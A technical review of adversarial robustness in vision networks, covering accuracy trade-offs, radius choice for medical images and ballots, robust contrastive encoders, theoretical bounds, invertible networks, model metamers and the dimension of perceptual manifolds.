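On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images also falls as the training radius grows from 4/255 to 16/255.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on the training method and data as well as the radius. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the training method in *SORA* reached 57.26% accuracy on unaltered images at 8/255. N-FGSM, an earlier fast method, reached 49.38% at the same radius and was also slightly less robust. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.68% at 8/255 with 500 million training images, most of them synthetic. The best CIFAR-10 networks without robust training score close to 100%, so the loss was only about 6 points.

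Lost accuracy and excessive invariance can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A model can mislabel unaltered images even at a radius too small to change any image's meaning. The certified MNIST network classified ordinary digits well despite being excessively invariant.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, show how accuracy can fall at a small radius. They took small medical images, chose a random wrong class for each, and altered the image by at most 4/255 so that a trained network predicted that class. They then trained a new network on the altered images, with the wrong classes as labels. Only the alterations linked the images to these labels. Yet when tested on unaltered images with their true labels, the new network reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on PathMNIST,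 a set of tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing.

So patterns that an attacker can reverse with a change of 4/255 help predict the right class. Robust training discourages a network from using them, which lowers accuracy. Adversarial training at 4/255 reduced balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

Robust training lowered scores on clean images but generally raised them on degraded ones, often by a large margin. After blurring, added noise, compression and similar corruptions, the robust network scored 45.78% on PathMNIST against 24.89% for the ordinary one, and 60.90% against 27.72% on OctMNIST. Robust training helped on four of the five datasets, with pneumonia X-rays as the exception. Mouton and colleagues did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images; doing so might have narrowed the gap.

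### Medical images and ballots

Researchers have not agreed on a radius for medical images. For PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues use 4/255, while *SORA* uses 8/255. *SORA* notes that classes in PathMNIST lie closer together than in CIFAR-10 and that the images have finer textures, which is a reason for a smaller radius. Mouton and colleagues say that their altered images would look unchanged to a specialist, but neither paper reports asking specialists to label its altered images. At 8/255, the *SORA* network classified 84.88% of unaltered PathMNIST images correctly and 35.54% under AutoAttack. Without expert labels for the attacked images, nobody knows how many of the errors are the network's failures and how many come from changes that would alter a specialist's reading.

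Ballots have only two classes, and in one version of the task the class-change distance follows from simple arithmetic. *Busting the Paper Ballot* studies networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. The training labels come from an optical scanner, which calls a bubble marked if it absorbs enough light. Suppose that the scanner's rule is a threshold τ on the average brightness m(x). Changing every pixel by ε in the same direction moves the average by ε, and no other change within the ℓ∞ limit moves it further. As long as the pixels have room to move, then,

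ε*(x) = |m(x) − τ|.

If the threshold is 0.70, a blank bubble with an average brightness of 0.90 has a class-change distance of 0.20, or 51/255. For a faint pencil mark at 0.69, the distance is 0.01, less than 3/255. Any single radius large enough to protect the blank bubble well would also include changes that alter the faint mark's correct label.

The value of ε*(x) also depends on the choice of oracle. Many election rules count a mark according to the voter's intent, and a thin tick may show intent without absorbing much light. An auditor and a scanner can then label the same bubble differently.

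The researchers trained networks on clear bubbles alone, and on the same bubbles plus 423,703 artificial marks close to the scanner's threshold, then attacked only the clear bubbles. A small convolutional network trained without the borderline marks withstood every attack at 32/255, but its accuracy on the combined data was only 77.8%. Training with the borderline marks raised that to 91.7%, but robust accuracy on clear bubbles fell to 82.4% at 8/255, 50% at 16/255 and zero at 32/255. Most other networks also became less robust, though VGG-16, a deeper one, became more robust. The conflict may not be inevitable, since a clear bubble can be far enough from the threshold to allow a radius of 32/255, but training on clear bubbles alone doesn't teach a network where the scanner's threshold is.

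The perturbations a ballot reader has to withstand also depend on the medium. Changes of 16/255 are noticeable on a screen, but the researchers judged them unnoticeable on paper. Printing and scanning can also weaken the attack. At 16/255, the small network trained with borderline marks misread every attacked blank bubble in digital form, but none after the researchers printed and scanned the images and removed the noise. A linear classifier misread all of them in both cases.

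Elections also require higher robust accuracy than most image benchmarks do. In the researchers' example, 12% of ballots are left blank in a race, and a compromised printer's attack succeeds on 10% of bubbles. The attack creates votes on blank ballots and spoils some valid ones, which turns a two-point lead into a loss of about half a point. A robust accuracy of 90% would not prevent that, and the CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached only 73.71% at 8/255.

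## How does a large radius pull unrelated inputs together in a representation?

An encoder turns an image into a vector and leaves the labelling to a later step. It may be trained without labels, and in that case nothing in its training indicates whether a perturbation has changed the correct label. A robustness requirement for an encoder therefore limits the vector to moving only a small distance when the input changes within the radius.

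### Inputs that share a midpoint

Let g(x) be the representation of x, and require that

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ within ε of a training input x.

Suppose two training inputs, a and b, are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint m = (a + b)/2 is within ε of both, so g(m) lies within δ of g(a) and within δ of g(b). By the triangle inequality,

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ ‖g(a) − g(m)‖ + ‖g(m) − g(b)‖ ≤ 2δ.

If b is also within 2ε of a third training input c, then g(a) and g(c) are at most 4δ apart. In general, the representations of the two ends of a chain of n such links are at most 2nδ apart. This derivation uses no labels and holds for any encoder that meets the requirement. It assumes that the midpoint is a possible input, which is true of images but not of sentences.

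Many encoders scale their vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. With δ = 0.1, the vectors of two linked inputs are at most 0.2 apart, or an angle of about 11.5 degrees. Over five links, this bound grows to 1, or 60 degrees. Over ten links, it reaches 2, which any two vectors satisfy, but adding up angles instead of distances still limits the angle between the two ends of the chain to about 115 degrees. With δ = 0, every input on the chain gets the same vector, however long the chain is.

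A linear classifier trained later can still separate a from b when their vectors are 0.2 apart, by placing its boundary halfway between them. But each vector is then only 0.1 from the boundary, which is as far as an attacker may be able to move the vector.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, prove a general bound of this kind. For a linear classifier without an offset, the smallest ℓ2 change that flips a correct answer is at least

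cos θ · ‖g(x)‖ / L.

L is the fastest rate at which g changes anywhere in the search region around x, and θ is the angle between g(x) and the direction that favours the right class over its rival. For a and b, cos θ is 0.1 and g(x) has length 1. If L is 0.1/ε, the guaranteed distance is therefore exactly ε, as the midpoint argument suggests.

A slower-changing encoder therefore protects the later classifier only if the classes stay far enough apart in angle. That angle depends on the classifier, which does not exist yet when the encoder is trained, so the researchers try to reduce only L, by penalising the largest factor by which each hidden layer can stretch a vector. On MNIST, with a one-hidden-layer network, this made a newly trained classifier more robust without lowering its accuracy, so a slower-changing encoder can still keep the distinctions that a task needs.

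### Contrastive learning and collapse

The easiest way to satisfy the requirement is to give every input the same vector, which is called collapse. A constant encoder has δ = 0 at any radius, but it is useless. A less extreme way is to shrink the vectors. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) point out in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* that dividing a representation by a large constant makes it look more robust. Fixing the length of the vectors prevents shrinking but still permits collapse.

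Contrastive learning prevents collapse by pushing as well as pulling. It makes two random alterations of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and draws the vectors of these two views together while pushing the views of other images away. For two views u and v of one image, a common loss is

ℓ(u, v) = −log [ exp(s(u, v)/t) / Σ_w exp(s(u, w)/t) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, t is a positive constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over every view in the batch except u. A batch of 256 images has 512 views, so the sum has 511 terms. If the encoder has collapsed, all the terms are equal and the loss is log 511, about 6.24. If u and v have the same vector and the other 510 vectors are at right angles to it, the loss at t = 0.1 is about 0.02.

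Adversarial contrastive learning trains on the worst pair of views within the radius. In the form that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, set out, the loss for one image is

(1 + ω) · ℓ(ũ, ṽ) + (1 − ω) · ℓ(u, v),

where ũ and ṽ are the inputs that maximise ℓ within ℓ∞ distance ε of u and v. PGD searches for them, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked pair counts.

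Xu and colleagues justify this with a causal model in which content and style together produce an image, but only the content determines its label. They treat each image as its own class and assume that its altered copies stay in that class. When the radius exceeds the class-change distance ε*(x), however, some images in the ball have different content, and the loss still pulls their representations towards the original's.

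If the balls around views of two different images share a point, the loss pulls that point towards both images but also pushes the two images apart, so training can produce a larger δ instead of merging them. The 2nδ bound applies to an encoder that has met the requirement, but a low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee a particular δ.

Pushing different images apart also separates images of the same kind of object. Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Transfer Learning via Adversarial Contrastive Training*, drop the other images from the loss to avoid this. They add a penalty for the squared difference between the identity matrix and the average product of the two views' vectors. With 64-dimensional vectors, a constant encoder incurs a penalty of at least 63 before weighting, which discourages collapse. "Adversarial" in the title refers to a minimax form of this penalty, not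 to attacks on the images.

### Alterations that are too weak or too strong

A representation can avoid collapse and still be of little use for classification. *Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2022) describes an encoder that gives all views of an image the same vector and spreads the images evenly over the sphere, without regard to class. This encoder minimises the contrastive loss, but a linear classifier on top of it is hardly more accurate than guessing, which is right 1/K of the time for K classes.

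Wang and colleagues explain the success of contrastive learning by the overlap between altered versions, or views, of different images. Two photographs of different cars may look unalike, but a tight crop of each can show nearly the same wheel. An encoder that gives each car's views similar vectors must then give the two cars similar vectors. They draw a graph with one node per training image and a link between any two images that share a view. If the links connect all the images of a class, giving each image's views similar vectors also pulls the vectors for the class together.

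Their main bound makes the role of this gathering explicit:

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss − log(M/K) + √V + a term of order 1/√M.

M is the number of other images in the loss, and V is the variance of the vectors within a class. The classifier compares each vector with the average vector of each class. A similar lower bound holds, so when V is small the contrastive loss closely tracks the classification loss. Both bounds assume that every view keeps the class of its image. Images of different classes therefore cannot share a view, since that view would belong to both classes.

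HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) earlier used a related graph in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. Its nodes are the altered images themselves, and two are linked if they come from the same original. They proved that if the classes form connected parts of this graph, minimising a loss based on the graph's spectrum gives vectors from which a linear classifier can recover the classes.

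An example with four images on a line shows why the strength of the alterations matters. Two cats are at 0 and 1, two dogs are at 3 and 4, and an alteration can move an image by up to r. Below r = 0.5, no two images share a view, so the loss doesn't reward placing the cats near each other. From 0.5 to just under 1, the cats share views with each other, and so do the dogs. Once r reaches 1, the cat at 1 and the dog at 3 share the view at 2, so an encoder that aligns all views perfectly must give all four images the same vector.

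Both graph theories cover random alterations but not a worst-case ball, which is easy to add to the line example. A ball of radius ε around every view increases the reach from r to r + ε. With r = 0.4 and no ball, no images are linked. Adding ε = 0.2 links the images within each class, which helps, but ε = 0.6 links all four images. So with a larger ε, the random alterations must be smaller to keep the classes separate.

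This matters for real images because the balls surround views such as crops, which can be much closer together than whole photographs. In CIFAR-10, balls around whole training images of different classes first touch at a radius of 27/255. But a patch of blue sky from a photograph of a bird and one from a photograph of an aeroplane may differ by less than 16/255 in every pixel, in which case their balls overlap at the customary radius of 8/255. If all views of each photograph have vectors within η of one another, the vector of any view of the bird photograph is then within 2η + 2δ of the vector of any view of the aeroplane photograph.

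The design of DynACL, which Xu and colleagues use as a baseline, fits this reasoning. It starts with strong random alterations and gradually weakens them while adjusting the loss parameter ω. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it achieved 69.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.5% under attack. Xu and colleagues raised these figures to 72.3% and 47.7% by also penalising differences in how attacks affect two randomly altered versions of an image. These results do not isolate the effect of reach, since DynACL changes the loss and the alterations together.

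### What a later classifier inherits

Several theorems connect the training of the encoder to the robustness of a classifier built on it. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, bound the classifier's average loss under attack by

(C − τ · ℓ₀) / (1 − τ) + an error term.

C is the adversarial contrastive loss, τ is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and ℓ₀ is the loss when all scores are equal. With ten equally common classes and the hinge loss, a standard classification loss, τ is 0.1 and ℓ₀ is 1. A collapsed encoder has C = 1, so the main term is (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1, which is the loss of a classifier that cannot tell any classes apart. The bound is useful only when C is below 1.

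For a fixed encoder, neither C nor robust error can fall as ε grows. For linear encoders, the bound on the error term also grows linearly with ε, though it shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. Another weakness of the theorem is that it treats the two members of a pair as independent draws from one class. Wang and colleagues object to this assumption in earlier theories because two views of one photograph resemble each other far more than two photographs of the same class do.

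Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, separate the two demands on an encoder. In their bound, the loss under attack is at most

√S · (1 + √D),

where S is the classifier's loss on unaltered images and D measures how far the attack shifts the overall distribution of vectors. They then replace S with a bound based on the ordinary contrastive loss. A collapsed encoder has D = 0 but a high contrastive loss, so it gains nothing. Tran and colleagues conclude that lowering the contrastive loss on unaltered images helps robustness as well as accuracy.

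But the bound in terms of S and D holds only if the radius is small enough to preserve labels. Suppose that cats and dogs form two tight clusters less than ε apart, and that an attacker swaps them. D compares only the overall distributions of vectors, which the swap leaves unchanged, so D is 0. S is almost 0 if the classifier was confident and correct before the attack. The bound would then put the loss under attack near 0, even though the classifier now labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Other linear classifiers are also vulnerable, because the attacker can move each image to whichever cluster gives the classifier a higher loss.

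### Information that survives an attack

Zhu and colleagues measure what an encoder preserves by mutual information, written I(X; Z), which is how much the representation Z = g(X) reveals about the input X. They define the vulnerability of g as the largest drop in this quantity when an attacker moves each input by at most ε:

RV_ε(g) = max over X′ of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ].

Their theorem is a lower limit on the robust error of every classifier h that uses the representation. If the k classes are equally common, then

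robust error of h(g(x)) ≥ 1 − [ I(X; Z) − RV_ε(g) + log 2 ] / log k.

The difference I(X; Z) − RV_ε(g) is the information left after the worst attack. Zhu and colleagues estimated it at 1.08 for a DenseNet121 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. With k = 10, the robust error is at least 1 − (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 23%, so no classifier on that representation can exceed 77% robust accuracy. For ordinary networks, the remaining information was near zero, which limits robust accuracy to about 30%. Actual robust accuracies were lower, around 50% for the robust networks and close to 0% for the ordinary ones. Both limits rest on estimates of mutual information, and the search for the worst attack was heuristic.

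For a fixed encoder, vulnerability also never decreases as the radius grows. But low vulnerability alone doesn't make an encoder useful. A constant encoder has zero vulnerability because it has no information to lose. With ten equally common classes, the theorem gives a lower bound of 70% on its error, and its true error is 90%. Zhu and colleagues therefore train encoders to keep as much information as possible under the worst attack.

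Unlike the distance δ, mutual information stays the same if an encoder squeezes all its vectors closer together but keeps them distinct, so the theorem captures loss of information but not crowding alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They trained the encoder without labels, then trained a small two-layer classifier on top of it.

| Encoder | Classifier | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
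|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Robust | Adversarially trained | 52.3% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training of the classifier did not make up for a vulnerable encoder, and it halved accuracy on unaltered images. When both encoders had ordinary classifiers, the robust one was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. So in this experiment, the encoder became robust at a radius of 8/255 without losing useful distinctions, although the same robust encoder did no better than the ordinary one on MNIST. Training the same architecture end to end with labels and attacks gave 70.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.5% on attacked ones.

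### Invariance to an attribute

Some related methods aim to learn representations that contain no information about a chosen attribute, such as whether a photograph contains snow. Removing this information can limit accuracy. Suppose a classifier has to recognise wolves, which appear in 80% of the photographs with snow and 20% of those without. If the representation is independent of snow, any classifier that uses it must predict "wolf" equally often in both groups. Its error rates in the two groups then add up to at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the groups are the same size, it is wrong at least 30% of the time, even if a classifier with access to the original photographs would make no mistakes.

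If the shares of positive labels in the two groups are p₀ and p₁, the two error rates add up to at least |p₁ − p₀|. If the attribute is the label itself, the sum is at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

Robustness within a radius concerns each input and its neighbours, whereas independence from an attribute concerns two whole groups. The bound carries over exactly if the encoder is perfectly invariant (δ = 0 around every input) and moving each input by at most 2ε can turn one group's distribution into the other's. The midpoint between each input and its partner in the other group is then within ε of both, so the partners get the same vector and the representation is independent of the attribute.

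Neither condition is likely to hold for photographs at commonly used radii. Adding snow to a landscape usually changes many pixels by far more than 16/255. If δ is above zero, the vectors of the two groups may be close but distinct, so a classifier can tell them apart on unaltered images. The calculation gives the damage only in the limiting case where the radius is large enough to erase a distinction completely. It doesn't predict how accuracy falls as the radius approaches that point.

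### Encoders trained at different radii

Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, compared several radii in contrastive training. They aimed to improve features rather than robustness, and measured accuracy only on unaltered images. Their method attacks one view of each image with a single gradient step. The attacked view also serves as a harder negative example, which training pushes away from the other images in the representation. The table shows the results for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with a linear classifier on top.

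| Training radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.27% | 53.79% | 40.11% |
| 0.03 | 83.32% | 55.52% | 41.62% |
| 0.07 | 83.13% | 54.96% | 41.46% |

Across three contrastive methods and five tests of each, a radius of 0.03 was best in 13 of 15 cases, and a radius of 0.07 still beat training without attacks in 14. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these radii are about 8/255 and 18/255. The pattern fits an intermediate radius being best, but the differences between the two radii are mostly below one percentage point and often within the variation between runs. Ho and Vasconcelos describe performance as quite stable across radii and suggest this is because the network normalises clean and attacked images separately, which may keep a large radius from distorting the features of clean images.

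Zou and Liu found a much steeper decline on CIFAR-10. They used a small network with two convolutional layers and classified each image by the nearest class average.

| Radius | Penalty on layer norms | Attack | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | PGD | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| 0.02 | none | PGD | 53.1% | 46.7% |
| 0.02 | none | one-step | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | one-step | 66.7% | 55.6% |

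Accuracy on unaltered images differs between the first two rows, so the radius apparently applies to training as well as to the attack. Doubling the radius from about 2.6/255 to 5.1/255 lowered that accuracy by 23 points. In the last row, at the same radius, a penalty on the size of the network's weights recovered 12 points of accuracy on unaltered images and 10 under attack. Vectors crowding together may explain some of the loss, but much of it must come from how this small network trains, because changing the penalty could not have lifted a limit set by the radius.

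The most recent measurements on large pretrained encoders use ordinary edits instead of perturbation balls. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edited images in nine ways, including JPEG compression, blurring and brightness changes, and ran them through six encoders. Four were from OpenAI's CLIP family, which learns from images paired with text, and two were from Meta's DINOv2. For each image, they computed the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the vectors of all its edited versions. This radius is close to a measured δ, because the largest distance from the original's vector is between one and two times the radius.

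The vectors often moved a long way, though less in transformer encoders than in convolutional ones of similar size. The movement also affected later tasks. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%, and average accuracy fell roughly linearly as the enclosing radius grew. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned encoders to reduce the movement, with a second loss term to preserve usefulness. Without that term, an encoder that gives every input the same vector would get a perfect score. They report that robustness improved without a loss of usefulness, which is possible because these edits rarely change what an image shows. A worst-case search over a ball containing the same edits would find at least as much movement, but in a ball that large, some of the movement would be appropriate because the image's meaning had changed.

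## Does robust training make features more or less invariant?

Tramèr and colleagues found that robust MNIST classifiers often gave an image the same label after it was changed so that people saw a different digit. Studies of hidden features, the numbers that make up a representation, seem to show the opposite. Ordinary networks can give almost the same representation to images that look nothing alike, and robust training makes such pairs harder to find. Both findings can be true of the same network because the studies differ in which output must stay the same, how much the input may change, and where the search starts.

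### What an ordinary classifier ignores

Most networks discard information layer by layer, so nobody can recover the image from the output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a fully invertible RevNet, which discards nothing. It produces as many numbers as the image contains, and running it backwards returns the exact image. For a task with C classes, the classifier uses only C of these numbers, called logits, and ignores the rest, called nuisance variables. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test images, about as many as the standard ResNet-18 (30.4%).

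Running an invertible network backwards can show what its classifier is invariant to, as in this two-pixel example. Suppose the network turns pixels a and b into their sum, a + b, and their difference, a − b, and classifies by the sum alone. The picture (0.9, 0.1) has the sum 1.0 and the difference 0.8, while (0.2, 0.6) has the sum 0.8 and the difference −0.4. Combining the first picture's sum with the second's difference and running the network backwards gives (0.3, 0.7). The right-hand pixel is now brighter, as in the second picture, but the classifier's output is the same as for the first picture because the sum is still 1.0.

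Jacobsen and colleagues used an invertible network to combine the logits from one image with the nuisance variables from another, on both MNIST and ImageNet. The resulting images looked like the ones that supplied the nuisance variables, but their class probabilities were exactly those of the images that supplied the logits. An ordinary ResNet cannot run backwards, so they used gradient descent to match its logits and found the same weakness.

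"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this invariance to the standard cross-entropy loss, which trains the logits to predict the label but not to use all the evidence. If two features each predict the label, a network can ignore one of them without increasing the loss. On MNIST, a second classifier that saw only the nuisance variables, the network outputs not used for classification, misclassified 0.34% of test digits, while the logits misclassified 0.39%, so the nuisance variables were just as informative about the label as the logits.

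Their alternative, independence cross-entropy, makes the network compete with this second classifier:

min over θ, max over φ of E [ −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n) ]

Here z_s is the logits, z_n is the nuisance variables, and q_φ is the second classifier's probability of the true label y. The second classifier learns to predict the label from z_n, and the network learns to prevent this. Another term pushes z_s and z_n towards independence.

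After this training, replacing the nuisance variables changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was, and test error stayed at 0.38%. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits. By Fano's inequality, which relates error to information, z_n therefore still has at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, although Jacobsen and colleagues take the higher error to mean that most of the label information is gone.

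This matters for their main theorem, which requires z_n to contain no label information. The theorem states that, under this and two other conditions, the logits contain as much label information after a shift in the data as the images did before it. The proof establishes the weaker result that the logits contain all the label information that remains after the shift.

A harder test added one pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the class, and removed it at test time. The invertible network's error was 57.1% with the ordinary loss and 34.7% with the new one, so the new loss reduced the network's reliance on the pixel but did not eliminate it. None of these networks was trained for robustness, so excessive invariance does not require a large perturbation radius.

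### Matching features in a robust network

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ordinary and robust networks directly. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and looked for a change to the first that would give it the representation of the second:

min over Δ of ‖g(x₁ + Δ) − g(x₂)‖₂

The representation g was the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. In the ordinary network, the altered image usually still looked like x₁, although its representation nearly matched that of x₂. In a network adversarially trained within an ℓ2 ball, the altered image looked like x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class the network had never seen in training.

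Engstrom and colleagues then limited the length of Δ. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the training radius.

Part of this result follows from robustness itself. If no change within ε of x₁ moves the representation by more than δ, then by the triangle inequality every input in that ball satisfies

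‖g(x₁ + Δ) − g(x₂)‖ ≥ ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ − δ.

If the representations g(x₁) and g(x₂) are 1 apart and a perturbation of size at most ε can move a representation by no more than δ = 0.1, the altered image's representation stays at least 0.9 from its target. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations larger than ε, and it is of no use if training has already drawn g(x₁) and g(x₂) together, as too large a radius can. The evidence that the effect extends far beyond the training radius is experimental. It relies on gradient descent, which can fail to find a match that exists, and Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye.

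### Model metamers

In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and altered it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image. About 20 people per experiment then assigned each resulting image to one of 16 categories.

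People could easily recognise metamers from early layers. Those from the last layers of ordinary networks looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance, though the networks classified them the same way as the original images. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, even though their training is explicitly designed to produce useful invariances.

Adversarial training made the metamers from late layers more recognisable to people in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried, though never as recognisable as natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often. This suggests that adversarial training removes invariances that a network shares with neither people nor other networks.

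More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relation. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network, support the distinction between robustness and recognisability, since they were about equally robust but one had much more recognisable metamers.

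Feather and colleagues explain this using sets of images. A network is robust if its set of cats includes every image that people cannot distinguish from a cat photograph. Its metamers, the images it treats like that photograph, are recognisable if they all fall within the human set of cats. Enlarging the network's set can make the network robust but its metamers less recognisable.

*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) studies the same question using "identically represented inputs", another name for metamers, and its results support the benefit of robust training. It compares architectures, losses and kinds of data augmentation. The invariances closest to human ones came from residual networks trained with both contrastive learning and adversarial perturbations in a norm ball.

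However, a network with more recognisable metamers does not necessarily have a brain-like representation. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examines nine robust ImageNet networks. Those with similar adversarial training closely resembled one another (similarity 0.69) but diverged from both ordinary networks and recordings from the macaque visual areas V4 and IT.

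### When only the answer has to stay the same

Keeping the probability of one class unchanged leaves far more freedom to alter an image than matching all 2,048 values in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, used this freedom to turn a photograph of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier while the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

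Their algorithm repeatedly moves the image towards the target, but removes the part of each step that would change the network's confidence:

step = η · ( d − (g·d / ‖g‖²) · g )

Here d is the difference between the target and the current image, g is now the gradient of the loss for "goose", and η sets the step size. If g = (1, 0) and d = (3, 4), the image moves in the direction (0, 4). A second small adjustment restores any confidence lost because the gradient changes along the way. In a photograph with about 150,000 values, removing one direction barely restricts movement toward the target.

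The method worked for both an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. For every pair among five photographs, the final image closely resembled the target while the network stayed confident in the source class. The robust network's images sometimes contained faint traces of the source. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the source and the final image, so Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that robust networks are under-sensitive far outside the radius used in training.

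If a network labels the terrier photograph correctly and is robust within a given radius of it, every image within that radius is also labelled a terrier. The final image, which the network labels a goose, must therefore lie outside the radius, even if it looks very similar to the terrier photograph. Robust training can prevent label changes near that photograph, but it doesn't ensure that images farther away look like geese when the network labels them as geese.

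### Perceptual manifolds

Instead of following individual paths, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They define the perceptual manifold of class c as

PM = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives the class. To sample it, they fill an image with random values and use a procedure modelled on PGD to raise the log-probability of c, limited only by the permitted brightness range, until the probability passes 0.9. Many random starts give a cloud of samples.

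The participation ratio measures in how many directions the cloud spreads:

PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where the λ_j are the variances along its main axes. Three axes with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. It gives only a lower bound unless the number of samples is enormous.

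| Network and images | Values per image | PR of network's class | PR of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

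In the first row, the neighbour estimate is at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The WideResNet classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, yet the images sampled from its classes look like noise.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the region for a text was defined as all images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to it. A string of random letters gave a region of about the same dimension as meaningful descriptions. But natural photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a short description, so the 0.6 region for a cat description excludes ordinary photographs that CLIP would classify as cats. It contains images that gradient ascent has pushed to unusually high scores.

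Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, as measured by the participation ratio. A network with 43% robust accuracy had classes with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71%, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples looked like those animals. Robust ImageNet networks also had lower-dimensional manifolds.

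They propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills most of the input space lies close to every image. In a simplified model, the class is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, and its expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. For comparison, changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared length of 3. In real networks, too, the distance from random images to the manifold grew as its dimension fell.

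### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The correlation across 18 networks does not establish causation, since nobody lowered a network's dimension while holding everything else constant. The dimension also depends on the network's confidence as well as its decisions. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every answer, and therefore robust accuracy, unchanged, but it raises more inputs above a probability of 0.9. Robust networks typically assign the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images, so a threshold of 0.9 selects a more unusual set of inputs for them than for ordinary networks.

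The sampling method would also produce some of the relation between dimension and distance even if neither caused the other. Random noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a small change is enough to reach 0.9, the samples stay close to the noise and keep its high dimension. In a robust network the image has to move farther, so the gradient has more opportunity to impose a common structure.

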